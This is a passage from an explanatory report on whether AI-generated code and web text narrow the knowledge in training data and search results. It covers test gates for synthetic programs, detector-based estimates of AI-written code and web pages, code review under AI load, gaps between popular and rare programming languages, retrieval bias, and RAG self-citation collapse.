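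Lee and Liang disagree with Zhang's team at Apple about unfiltered output, perhaps because they used different sampling settings. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favours answers that are already common. Zhang's team got its best results with Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2, sampling from only the ten most likely tokens at each position. These settings bring the probabilities of the leading tokens closer together, which helps variety among common methods, but they exclude every token outside the top ten. The excluded tokens could easily include the name of a rarely used library, and tests on contest problems would not reveal the loss.

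### Why the results point in opposite directions

The filter used to select training programs explains why some models improved more than others. Zhou and colleagues held the number of programs and the training procedure fixed, and found a gain when programs had to pass tests but not when they only had to pass a syntax check. Song and colleagues never tried filtering with tests, although their formula covers it. Their results show that four weak filters failed to stop a decline, but give little evidence about whether tests would have stopped it.

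But the gate does not explain why Song and colleagues' models collapsed. Zhou and colleagues' syntax-only set contained only programs that had failed a test, yet their model's average score did not fall. SantaCoder lost almost half of its score in one round of retraining on a mixture that probably included some correct programs. Something besides the gate must have protected Zhou and colleagues' model.

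There are at least two possible explanations. The researchers kept their reference solutions in the training data, much as the accumulation experiments kept the original stories. In the game experiment, they also went back to the original model in every round, so damage from one round could reach the next only through the programs that round supplied. The single rounds run by Lee and Liang and by the Apple team also started from an undamaged model. Song and colleagues instead kept fine-tuning the same model, which retained all its earlier damage.

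Adding 5% outside code did not prevent the collapse, which suggests that a small amount of good data is not enough when the model itself keeps deteriorating. Milder training could also be part of the explanation. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time for code, so their relative importance is unknown. However, any developer can test the programs and restart from a sound model, and the collapse in Song and colleagues' experiment is a poor forecast for a developer who does both.

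### Tests and rare knowledge

A test that protects correctness can still eliminate rare knowledge. In the formula for gates, a program with *r* = 0 has *q* = 0 no matter how often the model writes it. If a program handles the obsolete calendar correctly using one of the 4,000 rare date libraries, but that library isn't installed on the test machine, the program fails and the gate rejects it. This could happen often. Song and colleagues' sample had many missing imports, and a gate that required a clean run would have rejected 78% of the programs in it without establishing whether they were correct.

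Randomly rejecting correct programs seems to do little harm. Zhou and colleagues discarded three quarters of the correct programs for each problem, kept the training set the same size by drawing on the rest, and found no measurable loss in pass@1. Filling a quarter of the set with incorrect programs lowered pass@1 by 1.6 points. The first result is reassuring for ordinary problems, where one correct program can replace another, but it doesn't apply to a gate that rejects every program using a particular library, because no similar programs remain to replace them.

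Wrong rejections matter more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns to avoid whatever the check rejects. When Zhou and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning and marked a quarter of correct programs as failures, the model's attempts during training scored 0.608 on the true tests, compared with 0.696 when the marking was accurate. If the test machine lacked a library, correct programs that used it would fail, and the model would learn not to use it. Developers can prevent this by installing the library and writing tests that need it, but only if they know it exists.

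## AI-written code in public repositories, and the tools it favours

Claim 3 concerns machine-written code that programmers publish and model developers later collect, rather than programs that model developers generate for training and can test. The amount of this published code is hard to measure because GitHub records who submitted a change but not who or what wrote it. Researchers estimate it either from the style of the code or from marks that AI tools leave.

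### Judging code by its style

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to tell machine-written Python functions from human ones. Most of their human examples dated from 2018, before capable code models existed. They used one language model to describe each human function in English and another to write a new function from the description, so that each human example had a machine-written counterpart that did the same job. They then ran the classifier on 31 million functions from public Python projects.

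By December 2024, AI was writing an estimated 30.1% of the functions that US programmers published, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. Among US programmers, the estimated share was 41% for people who had just joined GitHub and 28% for the most experienced.

A classifier flags some human-written functions and misses some machine-written ones, so the share it flags is not the share that AI wrote. Suppose it flags a share *t* of machine-written functions, a share *f* of human-written ones and a share *d* of all the functions it examines. If AI wrote a share *y* of them, then *d* = *ty* + *f*(1 − *y*), and so *y* = (*d* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). Daniotti and colleagues measured *t* and *f* on examples whose origin they knew, and used this formula to correct their estimates.

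The correction is accurate only if those two rates are. With invented values of *t* = 90%, *f* = 10% and *d* = 34%, the formula gives 30%. If people have changed their style since 2018 and the classifier now flags 20% of human functions, the same 34% means that AI wrote only 20%. If *f* is still 10% but the classifier catches only 60% of the functions that newer models write, the result is 48%. The estimate for 2020 was about 0%, so human style had apparently not changed much by then. That check is impossible for later years, because nobody knows which recent functions people wrote unaided.

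Newer tools are a problem for this method. The classifier was trained on functions written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and *Agent or Human?* (2026) shows that detectors can do badly on a tool missing from their training data. The study covered 7.8 million commits (saved sets of changes) by people and five coding agents, with the agents' signatures hidden. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be machine-written 86% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. It relied mostly on long commit messages and the size of the change, and little on the code itself. When the researchers left Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, out of the training data, one detector scored 52% on its commits.

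Mao and colleagues, who searched for code with comments crediting an AI tool, offer a likely reason. On most of their measures of structure, the published AI code was almost the same as human code from the same project. Duplication was one of the larger differences, with 14% of lines in the AI files duplicating other code, compared with 28% in the human files. The AI code was less repetitive by this measure, but the duplication detector finds near-verbatim repetition, so it would miss programs that use the same library in different words.

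### Counting the marks that agents leave

Coding agents often label their changes, either by submitting them from their own accounts or by adding a line to the commit message that names the AI as co-author. Searching for these labels produces few false positives but misses unlabelled AI-written code. Users can turn the labels off, and merging several commits into one can remove them, so counts based on them are minimums.

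The measured share of commits with marks of AI use depends heavily on which projects researchers examine. The analyst firm RedMonk looked at fifteen large projects in the first half of 2026 and found such marks on under 1% of commits. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers the same months for 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used software packages, and reports 4.13%. The choice of projects accounted for about three percentage points of the difference, and searching for two additional kinds of mark accounted for about half a point. Over a full year, ten repositories supplied 41% of the marked commits.

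*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searches established GitHub projects for signatures left by coding agents and for files that agents use. Its follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), does the same for projects created after August 2025. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts the marks agents leave on pull requests across public GitHub.

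| Source | What it examined | Date | Share with a mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | Commits to widely used packages | August 2025 | 0.5% |
| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | Commits to widely used packages | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| Robbes and colleagues | 127,670 established projects | April 2026 | 26% |
| Robbes and colleagues | 12,794 new projects | April 2026 | 72% |
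| Amplifying | Pull requests in 32 languages | October 2026 | 30.1% |
| Amplifying | 1,990 of the newest pull requests | November 2026 | 17.8% |

The two figures for projects are high partly because a single trace of agent use is enough to count a project. Among the new projects with traces, about 41% had agent marks on more than a fifth of their commits. The sample also included only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, which a person can reach in a few months more easily with an agent than without one. But a lot of agent work probably leaves no marks. The median unmarked commit added 10 lines in the established projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues consider it implausible that people became so much more productive unaided, and suspect that agents helped with some of the unmarked commits.

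Amplifying published its two figures about a month apart, so the gap between them is a reason to doubt their precision. According to Amplifying's *Methodology*, counts based on declared authorship can vary by 30 to 40% between runs. Some of its data series also look broken. For example, the report's weekly count for Google's agent Jules is nine pull requests, but its text still describes Jules as growing fast.

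Counts of AI coding agents' activity depend heavily on the method. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) used several methods together and found 850,157 Claude Code commits in one snapshot of public repositories. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them. Counting pull requests instead of commits also changes the ranking of agents, since OpenAI's Codex is the largest by pull requests but almost absent from commits.

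Their data up to April 2026 contained 886,122 Claude Code commits. Amplifying attributes 188 million to it by the end of November, including 3.8 million in the latest week. Even at that weekly rate, commits since April would total only about 116 million, so the two counts must differ in coverage as well as date. Still, every series that tracks signed agent work as a whole over time rises steeply, so claim 3 holds at least for public repositories.

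### From repositories to a training corpus

None of these figures measures the share of AI-written code in a training corpus. A one-line commit counts the same as one that adds ten thousand lines, and most of the figures describe new work, which is added to a large stock of older code.

Suppose a corpus holds ten years' worth of human code, and people keep adding to it at the same rate. If AI writes 30% of all new code, its share of the corpus reaches 12.5% after five years. If models write three times as much as people do, that share reaches 50%. The result depends heavily on how much code models write relative to people, which the counts of signatures do not measure.

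Developers could also keep such code out of their training data. OpenAI's filters for Codex in 2021 removed files that a program had probably generated, but models wrote little public code then. The studies above measure what reaches GitHub, not whether developers now exclude agents' work. Commits signed by agents would be easy to drop, but finding unsigned ones would require a classifier, and the results in *Agent or Human?* suggest that it would be a poor one. Suppose 30 of every 100 functions are machine-written, and a filter removes 70% of those and, by mistake, 20% of the human ones. Nine machine-written functions and 56 human ones remain, so the AI share is still about 14%, and the corpus has lost a fifth of its human code, some of which may have shown how to use a rare library.

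### Whether people still check the code

Reviewers can keep bad code out of a repository by rejecting it. The best record of how code review is changing comes from a private company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the project) per engineer. The company met the goal in ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

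| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment that a person wrote | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. Pull requests across the whole company received less review because reviewers had so many more to read.

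He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures are coarse, and neither would reveal a security hole that nobody had noticed.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. By the formula in the previous section, a gate that accepts 85% of all programs can raise the share of any kind of program by a factor of at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, though it could still eliminate a rare kind entirely. The formula leaves out that reviewers also use comments to persuade authors to improve code before it is merged, but those comments declined most.

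This company's code is private, so it may never reach a public corpus. Amplifying examined 268 merged agent pull requests in public repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). Only 44% had a human reviewer other than the author. The sample is small, and the rate varied widely between agents. An author who merges an agent's work without another reviewer may still have read it carefully.

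AI can also help with reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it generate comments on its own. But the survey found no evidence that AI review removes the strain of having more to review because of AI.

### Success in popular and rare languages

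Machine-written code could also reduce variety if models work much better with popular tools and programmers choose their tools accordingly. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested for this performance gap in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, whose title refers to the saying that the rich get richer. They took 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site where people practise programming, and had five models try to solve each one in nine languages, with one attempt per language. LeetCode then ran the answers against its tests.

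The table gives pass@1 for two of the models. The last column shows how many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 3,011 answers failed to compile or crashed when LeetCode ran them.

| Language | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini answers that did not compile or crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 79.81% | 67.92% | 726 |
| C++ | 78.81% | 68.65% | 757 |
| Java | 79.38% | 68.65% | 778 |
| JavaScript | 75.69% | 64.50% | 781 |
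| Rust | 71.24% | 51.81% | 1,328 |
| Erlang | 24.31% | 1.26% | 2,969 |
| Racket | 20.82% | 17.10% | 2,384 |

Erlang is a language for systems that must keep running, such as telephone networks, and Racket is used mainly in teaching and research. DeepSeek-V3's gap between Python and Erlang was widest, in relative terms, on hard problems. It solved 89% of the easy problems in Python and 49% in Erlang, and 59% of the hard ones in Python and under 5% in Erlang. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the small amount of Erlang and Racket code in training data.

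The last column suggests that the test itself caused part of it. A model that solves two thirds of the problems in Java can surely write Java that compiles, yet about a quarter of its Java answers did not. Nearly the same number of answers also failed this way in four very different languages, which points to a shared cause. LeetCode runs an answer by calling a function with a particular name and parameters, and normally supplies a template that contains them, but the prompt printed in the paper includes only the problem's title and description. An answer with the wrong function name fails to compile in Java and crashes in Python, however good the solution is. The model's training data probably included many LeetCode answers in Python and few in Erlang, so it would get the name wrong much more often in Erlang.

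Qwen3-Turbo's results also fit this explanation. It solved 33% of the problems in Go but only 2% in Rust, where 2,915 of its 3,011 answers did not compile. Rust is not an obscure language, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 71% of the problems in it.

Some of the gap would probably remain with a better prompt, because among Gemini's answers that did compile, LeetCode accepted 91% in Java and 62% in Racket. This comparison still mixes skill with memory, since public solutions to LeetCode problems are far more common in popular languages. Gu and colleagues treat such overlap between test problems and training data as part of a language's popularity. That is reasonable for judging how useful a model is today, but the overlap makes the test a poor guide to how well the model could handle a new problem in Racket.

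The five models came out between July 2024 and June 2025 and are well behind current ones. The test also gave each model a single attempt with no chance to run its code. Most of the Erlang failures were of a kind that a compiler reports, so a coding agent with an Erlang compiler would see the error message and try again. These scores are therefore good evidence that a gap existed in 2025, but not of its size in late 2026.

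### Building whole applications

Gu and colleagues also asked coding assistants to build 17 small applications, such as a library catalogue and a cinema booking system, with each of six combinations of frameworks. A framework is a ready-made structure for a particular kind of program. The assistants ran on Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-5. The experimenters wrote no code and only passed error messages back until the application worked or they reached a limit.

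The assistants completed most of the applications, often within three attempts, when they used three established combinations built around Spring Boot, Express and Django. With Svelte and FastAPI, or SolidJS and Actix, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked. This is stronger evidence of a lasting gap than the LeetCode scores, because here the assistants could respond to errors.

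It is less clear whether popularity explains this. FastAPI had about 89,000 stars on GitHub, more than Django or Spring Boot. But FastAPI is newer than both, so models may have less old code to learn from, which its star count would not reflect.

Gu and colleagues compared three combinations on each of eight further tasks. They report that mainstream combinations, labelled A, needed one or two rounds of correction, while niche ones, labelled C, needed between five and ten. In the printed prompts, however, option A is Rust for one task and Elixir, a language related to Erlang, for another, while option C for the Rust task is Python. If the results follow the printed labels, they do not measure the effect of popularity.

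The prompts in all these tasks named the tools, so they tested the models' skill, not their preferences. On preferences, Gu and colleagues cite *LLMs Love Python* (2025), an earlier study by Twist, Zhang and colleagues. It found that models used NumPy, a popular package for numerical work, in up to 48% of completions even where alternatives might have suited the task better. They also chose Python for 58% of performance-critical tasks where a faster language such as Rust might have been better. A model could write excellent Rust and still choose Python, so improving its skills would not necessarily make its choices more varied.

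### Whether programmers have changed their tools

Language models' greater skill with popular tools creates a feedback loop only if it changes which tools programmers choose and the code they then publish widens the skill gap in the next model. Gu and colleagues describe such a loop but did not measure tool adoption. They call it an open question how much AI adds to the advantages that popular tools already had.

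The closest thing to a measurement is Robbes and colleagues' study of new projects, which compares the programming languages of new and established projects that use agents.

| Language | Share of established projects | Share of new projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TypeScript | 21.4% | 30.7% |
| Python | 14.1% | 20.3% |
| Rust | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| Elixir | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| C++ | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Java | 3.1% | 0.7% |

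The loop predicts the growth of Python and TypeScript, but not the fall of Java, which has an enormous amount of public code and in which DeepSeek-V3 did as well as in Python. Rust doubled its share despite having less public code than Java. Robbes and colleagues point out that Rust's compiler checks a great deal before a program runs, which gives an agent detailed feedback. If that is why Rust grew, agents are shifting people towards languages that are easy to check, not simply towards common ones.

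The comparison cannot establish either explanation. Both groups consist of projects that use agents, so an answer would require new projects that don't use agents. Many of the new projects are tools for AI itself, and Python and TypeScript were already the usual choices for such tools. The study's table also leaves out languages with few projects. The closest it has to a rare language is Elixir, with 40 established projects and 29 new ones, and it does not include Erlang or Racket.

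Results from the company that He and colleagues studied point to a possible reason for programmers to switch languages. Developers who started using AI opened 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The company's old core is in Ruby, and its newer services are in TypeScript, Python and Go. A manager who saw this might well move work away from Ruby. But old code is often harder to change in any language, so the age of the code could explain the difference.

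The evidence on libraries points weakly against a loop. Daniotti and colleagues compared each US programmer's output at times of lower and higher AI use. At an AI share of 30%, programmers made 2.4% more commits, added 2.2% more new libraries and used 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. The researchers conclude that AI encourages exploration, including of combinations that nobody in their data had used before.

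The increases are close to the increase in commits, so people tried new libraries about as often per commit as before, and most of the extra exploration may reflect extra work. Some people may also have taken up an AI tool and a new kind of project at the same time, in which case the tool did not cause the exploration. Even so, if AI had been steering people strongly towards libraries they already used, the number of new libraries per commit would probably have fallen. The data end in 2024, before agents wrote whole projects.

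People also use agents outside the most popular languages. Among the 32 languages Amplifying tracks, Swift, used mostly for Apple devices, had the largest share of marked pull requests in October 2026, at 42.6%. Of the sixteen package collections in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, the one for Julia, a language for scientific computing, had the highest share of marked commits, though that was only 51 of 682.

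A loop would also reduce a rare language's share of the corpus sooner than the amount of code in that language. Suppose a rare language has 10,000 public projects and gains 1,000 a year, and AI tools then cause the number of new projects to fall by a tenth each year. After five years, the language gains only about 590 projects a year, but its total has still grown to almost 13,700. The next model has more examples of the language than the last one, even if popular languages have grown much faster. The knowledge most at risk is recent, such as how to use a new version of the language or a library released after most newcomers had chosen other languages.

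### Giving models the documentation

A model that has seen few examples of a tool can still read about it. Many projects now include files of instructions for agents. In October 2026, a census of 22,854 active GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars found such a file in about a quarter of them (*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, 2026). The files are less common in the packages that other software depends on most, where 6.2% of repositories had one in July 2026, according to *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*. Almost none of the surviving files in those repositories dated from before April 2025.

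Neither count measures whether the files improve an agent's work, but earlier results make it plausible that they could. Agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment imitated the code around them, good or bad, and models in Narula and colleagues' tests almost always used an algorithm when the prompt named it. A page of correct Erlang examples, together with a compiler, addresses the most common kind of failure in Gu and colleagues' test.

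Instructions inside a project have less effect on the choice of tools, because they reach only agents already working in that project. A programmer who asks a model for a date library has not yet opened any library's repository. A rare library's maintainers can therefore write excellent documentation for agents and still gain no new users from it, unless the programmer already knows the library's name or the model finds it by searching.

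## Search results and machine-written web pages

A model that has never learned about a rare library can still find it by searching, if the search engine returns a page about it. People who fear that AI is eroding rare knowledge often argue that search results have already got worse, and they often cite a study of product reviews.

### A year of product reviews

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, wrote 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results for each query in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. The results came from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results.

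Affiliate links earn a page's owner a commission when a reader buys something. Pages with such links made up 29% of the results on Startpage, 42% on Bing and 41% on DuckDuckGo, but only 2.35% of a large sample of popular web pages. Comparing the results with that sample exaggerates the problem, because most web pages have nothing to do with shopping. ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks the same sample mainly by matching words, is a fairer benchmark. Affiliate pages made up 18% of its results, although it also returned fewer reviews.

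On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and longer text, with simpler and more repetitive wording. The averages cover thousands of pages at each rank and are of little use for predicting where any one page will appear.

The search engines did act against spam. Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Several spam sites disappeared from the results after the changes of August and September 2022, and those of February and April 2023 had smaller effects. Affiliate pages slowly regained their positions between changes, so Bevendorff and colleagues call most of the improvements short-lived. Even so, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing cut the number of links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023. The vocabulary of the results kept getting more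 repetitive on all the engines.

The study shows that commissions and search rankings together reward pages that resemble each other, but it doesn't show that AI caused the resemblance. The researchers didn't use a detector for machine-written text or examine model training, and they began collecting data three months before ChatGPT was released. People were already mass-producing such pages, and language models have since made them much cheaper to write.

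### How much of the web models have written

The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, measured AI text directly in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from July 2026. They scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI) with a detector called Open Pangram, and counted pages that scored at least 0.2 as written or substantially edited by AI. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages met this threshold. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

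The figures differ because the full sample includes many pages older than ChatGPT. If the detector flags 35% of new pages and 1% of old ones, an overall rate of 10% means that about 26% of the sample is new. But according to the methodology the Pew Research Center published with the essay, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and these are not a random subset. If half of the sample is new, the detector flags only about 19% of the new pages. The 35% figure therefore applies to dated pages, which may well include more articles and blog posts than the web as a whole.

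Detector errors affect the two figures differently. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably almost all by mistake. The table corrects for detector errors with the formula used earlier for AI-written code. Its error rates are invented, except for that 1%.

| AI pages the detector catches | Human pages it flags by mistake | True share if it flags 10% of all pages | True share if it flags 35% of dated new pages |
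| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3% | 8% | 37% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 38% |
| 60% | 1% | 15% | 58% |
| 40% | 1% | 23% | 87% |

Human pages flagged by mistake matter more for the lower figure, while counting the machine-written pages that the detector missed would raise both. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the open one 96% of the time, mostly on pages that both classed as human. Pew also reports Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. Its value was 0.61, which suggests that the detectors agreed on only about half of the pages that either of them flagged. The overall trend is much more reliable than the result for any one page.

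Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, corrected for detector errors and got a much higher figure, 24% of pages in August 2026. They analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from 2019 onwards. They estimated their two detectors' error rates from texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, and allowed the rates to vary with features such as language and type of site.

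AI pages that Open Pangram missed are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 10% and 24%. It would have to miss more than 60% of AI pages, and at that rate about 90% of Pew's dated new pages would be AI-written, which is hard to believe. The two teams also selected pages differently. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, and weighted their sample to match the full crawl. They also included languages other than English, which should have lowered their figure because they found AI text more common in English.

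They also found that AI text had spread faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 in the two years before. It was least common, at 11.6% of pages, on the sites that other important sites link to most, such as Wikimedia and Mozilla. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, which include small businesses and personal pages. Pew found a similar divide between types of web address. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages but about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

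Common Crawl is also a source of training data for many models, so these figures support claim 3 for ordinary prose as well as code. The figures describe the data developers can collect, before filtering.

The AI-written share of new articles is higher and has levelled off. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports a count by Graphite, a search-marketing company. AI articles reached 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% in the second year, and have stayed near 50% since about January 2025. As with code, a constant AI share of new work can keep raising the AI share of all work.

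### Machine-written pages among the top results

Searchers see only a small part of the web, so the share of AI text in the top results could be quite different from the share across the whole web. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for whole sites whose prose is mostly machine-written. It judged each site on 15 pages, because a detector's mistakes on single pages tend to cancel out. The method mislabeled about 0.12% of sites archived in 2014, which people must have written.

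In 2025 the researchers sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries taken from the titles of wikiHow articles. At least one mostly machine-written site appeared in the top 10 for 43.8% of the queries and in the top 20 for 63.5%. A query counted even if only one of its results came from such a site, and the researchers' other figures imply that these sites supplied about 7.5% of all the results. Bing ranked them about the same as other sites, with a median position of 12 compared with 11 for the others.

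These figures are minimums. He and Govindan could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites in the results, and their detector misses text by the newest models. It recognised none of the test sites they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector recognised all the new test sites they tried it on, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the open one.

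Many of the machine-written sites had an obvious commercial purpose. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had together published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to one fictitious author. About two thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results had addresses already in use before 2023. Some had been dormant until somebody filled them with AI text, and others had switched from human writing to AI text.

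AI-written pages are somewhat rarer near the top of Google's results. *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) examined about 150,000 pages from the top 10 results in June 2026. Pages with at least 80% AI text made up 8.4% of those in first place and 11.7% of those in tenth. Law works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, and he used the company's AI detector. In an earlier Graphite analysis, which KVIA reprinted, AI articles made up about 14% of Google's results overall but 7% of those in first place.

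Law suspects that Google ranks AI-written pages lower because they are often worse, not because it detects AI. He adds that these pages may tend to appear on newer sites with less authority. His sample cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that a page with AI text can rank first.

### Whether ranking systems prefer machine text

Laboratory tests often find the opposite preference. Many search systems use neural retrievers, which turn the query and each passage into embeddings and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions meant to have the same meaning.

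The researchers measured how much of each retriever's top five results was machine text and how much was human text, giving more weight to higher positions. Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on passages that people had marked as relevant to a query. All five favoured machine text on every dataset, though not always by more than chance could explain. On MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries, a typical split was 54% machine text to 46% human, while the most extreme result on any dataset was 67% to 33%. The other eight retrievers had mixed preferences, and some clearly favoured human text.

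The bias towards machine text seems to come from the training examples. Passages that people mark as relevant and machine-written passages both tend to be a little more predictable to a language model and to use more specific words. A retriever that learns to rank passages with these features higher will therefore rank machine text higher too. When Huang and colleagues trained three of the neutral or human-leaning retrievers on relevance labels, all three shifted towards machine text. In one, the human share of the top five results on MS MARCO fell from 64% to 51%. Developers can reduce the bias by choosing irrelevant training passages that have the same surface features as the relevant ones, or by removing the part of each embedding that reflects those features.

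Other ranking methods do not consistently share this bias. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that word-matching systems vary in which kind of text they favour. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a language model grading documents for relevance gave AI rewrites no higher grades overall than the human originals.

These results don't contradict Google's tendency to rank AI pages lower. The laboratory tests compare two versions of the same content that differ only in style. On the web, AI pages often have different content from human ones and come from sites with fewer links. A search engine that uses links and reputation can therefore rank AI pages lower even if its text-matching component scores their style slightly higher.

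Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested what happens when machine-written pages multiply and a system ranks pages by their text alone. They collected ten pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions. A small model, instructed to optimise for search, then wrote 20 new articles per question by combining several of those pages. The researchers added the articles one at a time and ranked the growing pool by two methods, a standard word-matching formula and a small language model.

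| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten, word matching | AI share of top ten, language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

Answers that a model wrote from the top ten stayed about as accurate as before, at around 68% to 70%. Some of the preference for the new articles may have been justified, since 67% of them contained the correct answer, compared with 52% of the Google pages. When the researchers instead added articles with deliberate errors, the language model kept almost all of them out of the top ten, but they took 19% of the places under word matching.

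Accuracy held steady even though, with word matching, only about two of the ten original pages for each question were still in the top ten at the end. Losing those pages did little harm on questions whose answers appeared on many pages, because the new articles repeated those answers. Rare knowledge was more at risk, because a detail found on only one original page could easily have dropped out of both the new articles and the top ten.

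### When a model reads its own answers

In that experiment, every new article drew on the original pages. On the web, a person can also publish a chatbot's answer as an article, which the chatbot can then find the next time somebody asks the same question. The model's answers can become narrower this way even if nobody retrains it. Gregory Druck and Ethan Smith of Graphite simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers using documents found by a search.

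They used 1,019 questions, mostly requests for comparisons such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" Each simulation started from pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries had actually cited. In every round, a model answered the question ten times, expanded one or all of its answers into articles, and used those articles as sources in the next round. Druck and Smith did this in three ways:

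- In Replace All, new articles took the place of every source in each round.
- In Replace One, a single new article took the place of one original source in each round, until no originals remained.
- In Search, the originals stayed in a pool to which each round added one article, and a search tool chose the ten most relevant passages.

For comparison questions, the researchers counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same items. For other questions, the two answers in every pair they checked had to paraphrase each other. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. In the largest group, 742 comparison questions under the Search design, the share of collapsed questions rose from 7% to 74%. When the researchers added no new articles, the answers stayed as varied as usual.

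A single article could be enough to cause collapse, since 23% of comparison questions had collapsed after one round of Replace One, almost as many as the 29% under Replace All. The models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time when they were available, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human ones. Their articles answered the questions more directly than most pages did, but even among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited their own articles about three times as often as the original sources. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the models cited their own articles more because of their style or because the articles agreed with what the models would have said anyway.

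This loop resembles the retraining loops described earlier, but each round draws on a far smaller sample. If a model names a library in one out of ten answers and somebody publishes one answer as an article, there is a 90% chance that the article omits the library. In the simulations, items that few of the initial answers mentioned disappeared most often, but some popular items also disappeared by chance. Between 7% and 10% of the items that had appeared in every initial answer were missing at the end, and nine simulations of the Twitch question ended with different lists. Answers were somewhat less likely to collapse when the initial ones were longer and more varied.

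The simulations leave out a lot of what happens on the web. The only new pages were articles written by the same model that answered the questions. Druck and Smith excluded factual questions, where identical answers are usually a good sign. They also say their results do not prove that such a collapse is already happening.

Druck and Smith found that 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 were AI-written, up from 38.9% in January. These figures can't be compared directly with Law's much lower ones for Google, because Druck and Smith included pages that mixed human and AI text. In Law's sample, 44% of the pages in first place had at least 20% AI text. It is also unclear how many of the pages ChatGPT cited had come from ChatGPT. This matters because AI-written pages had little extra influence on a model unless that model had written them.

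### Looking for a rare programming answer

None of these studies focused on programming questions, so applying them to programmers is partly inference. The results a programmer gets probably depend heavily on how they phrase the question. "What is the best date library?" is a comparison question, like those that often collapsed in the simulations. Many pages can answer it, several models have probably written some of them, and a library that few answers mention is easily lost. A programmer who asks only this question may never hear of the library that handles the obsolete calendar.

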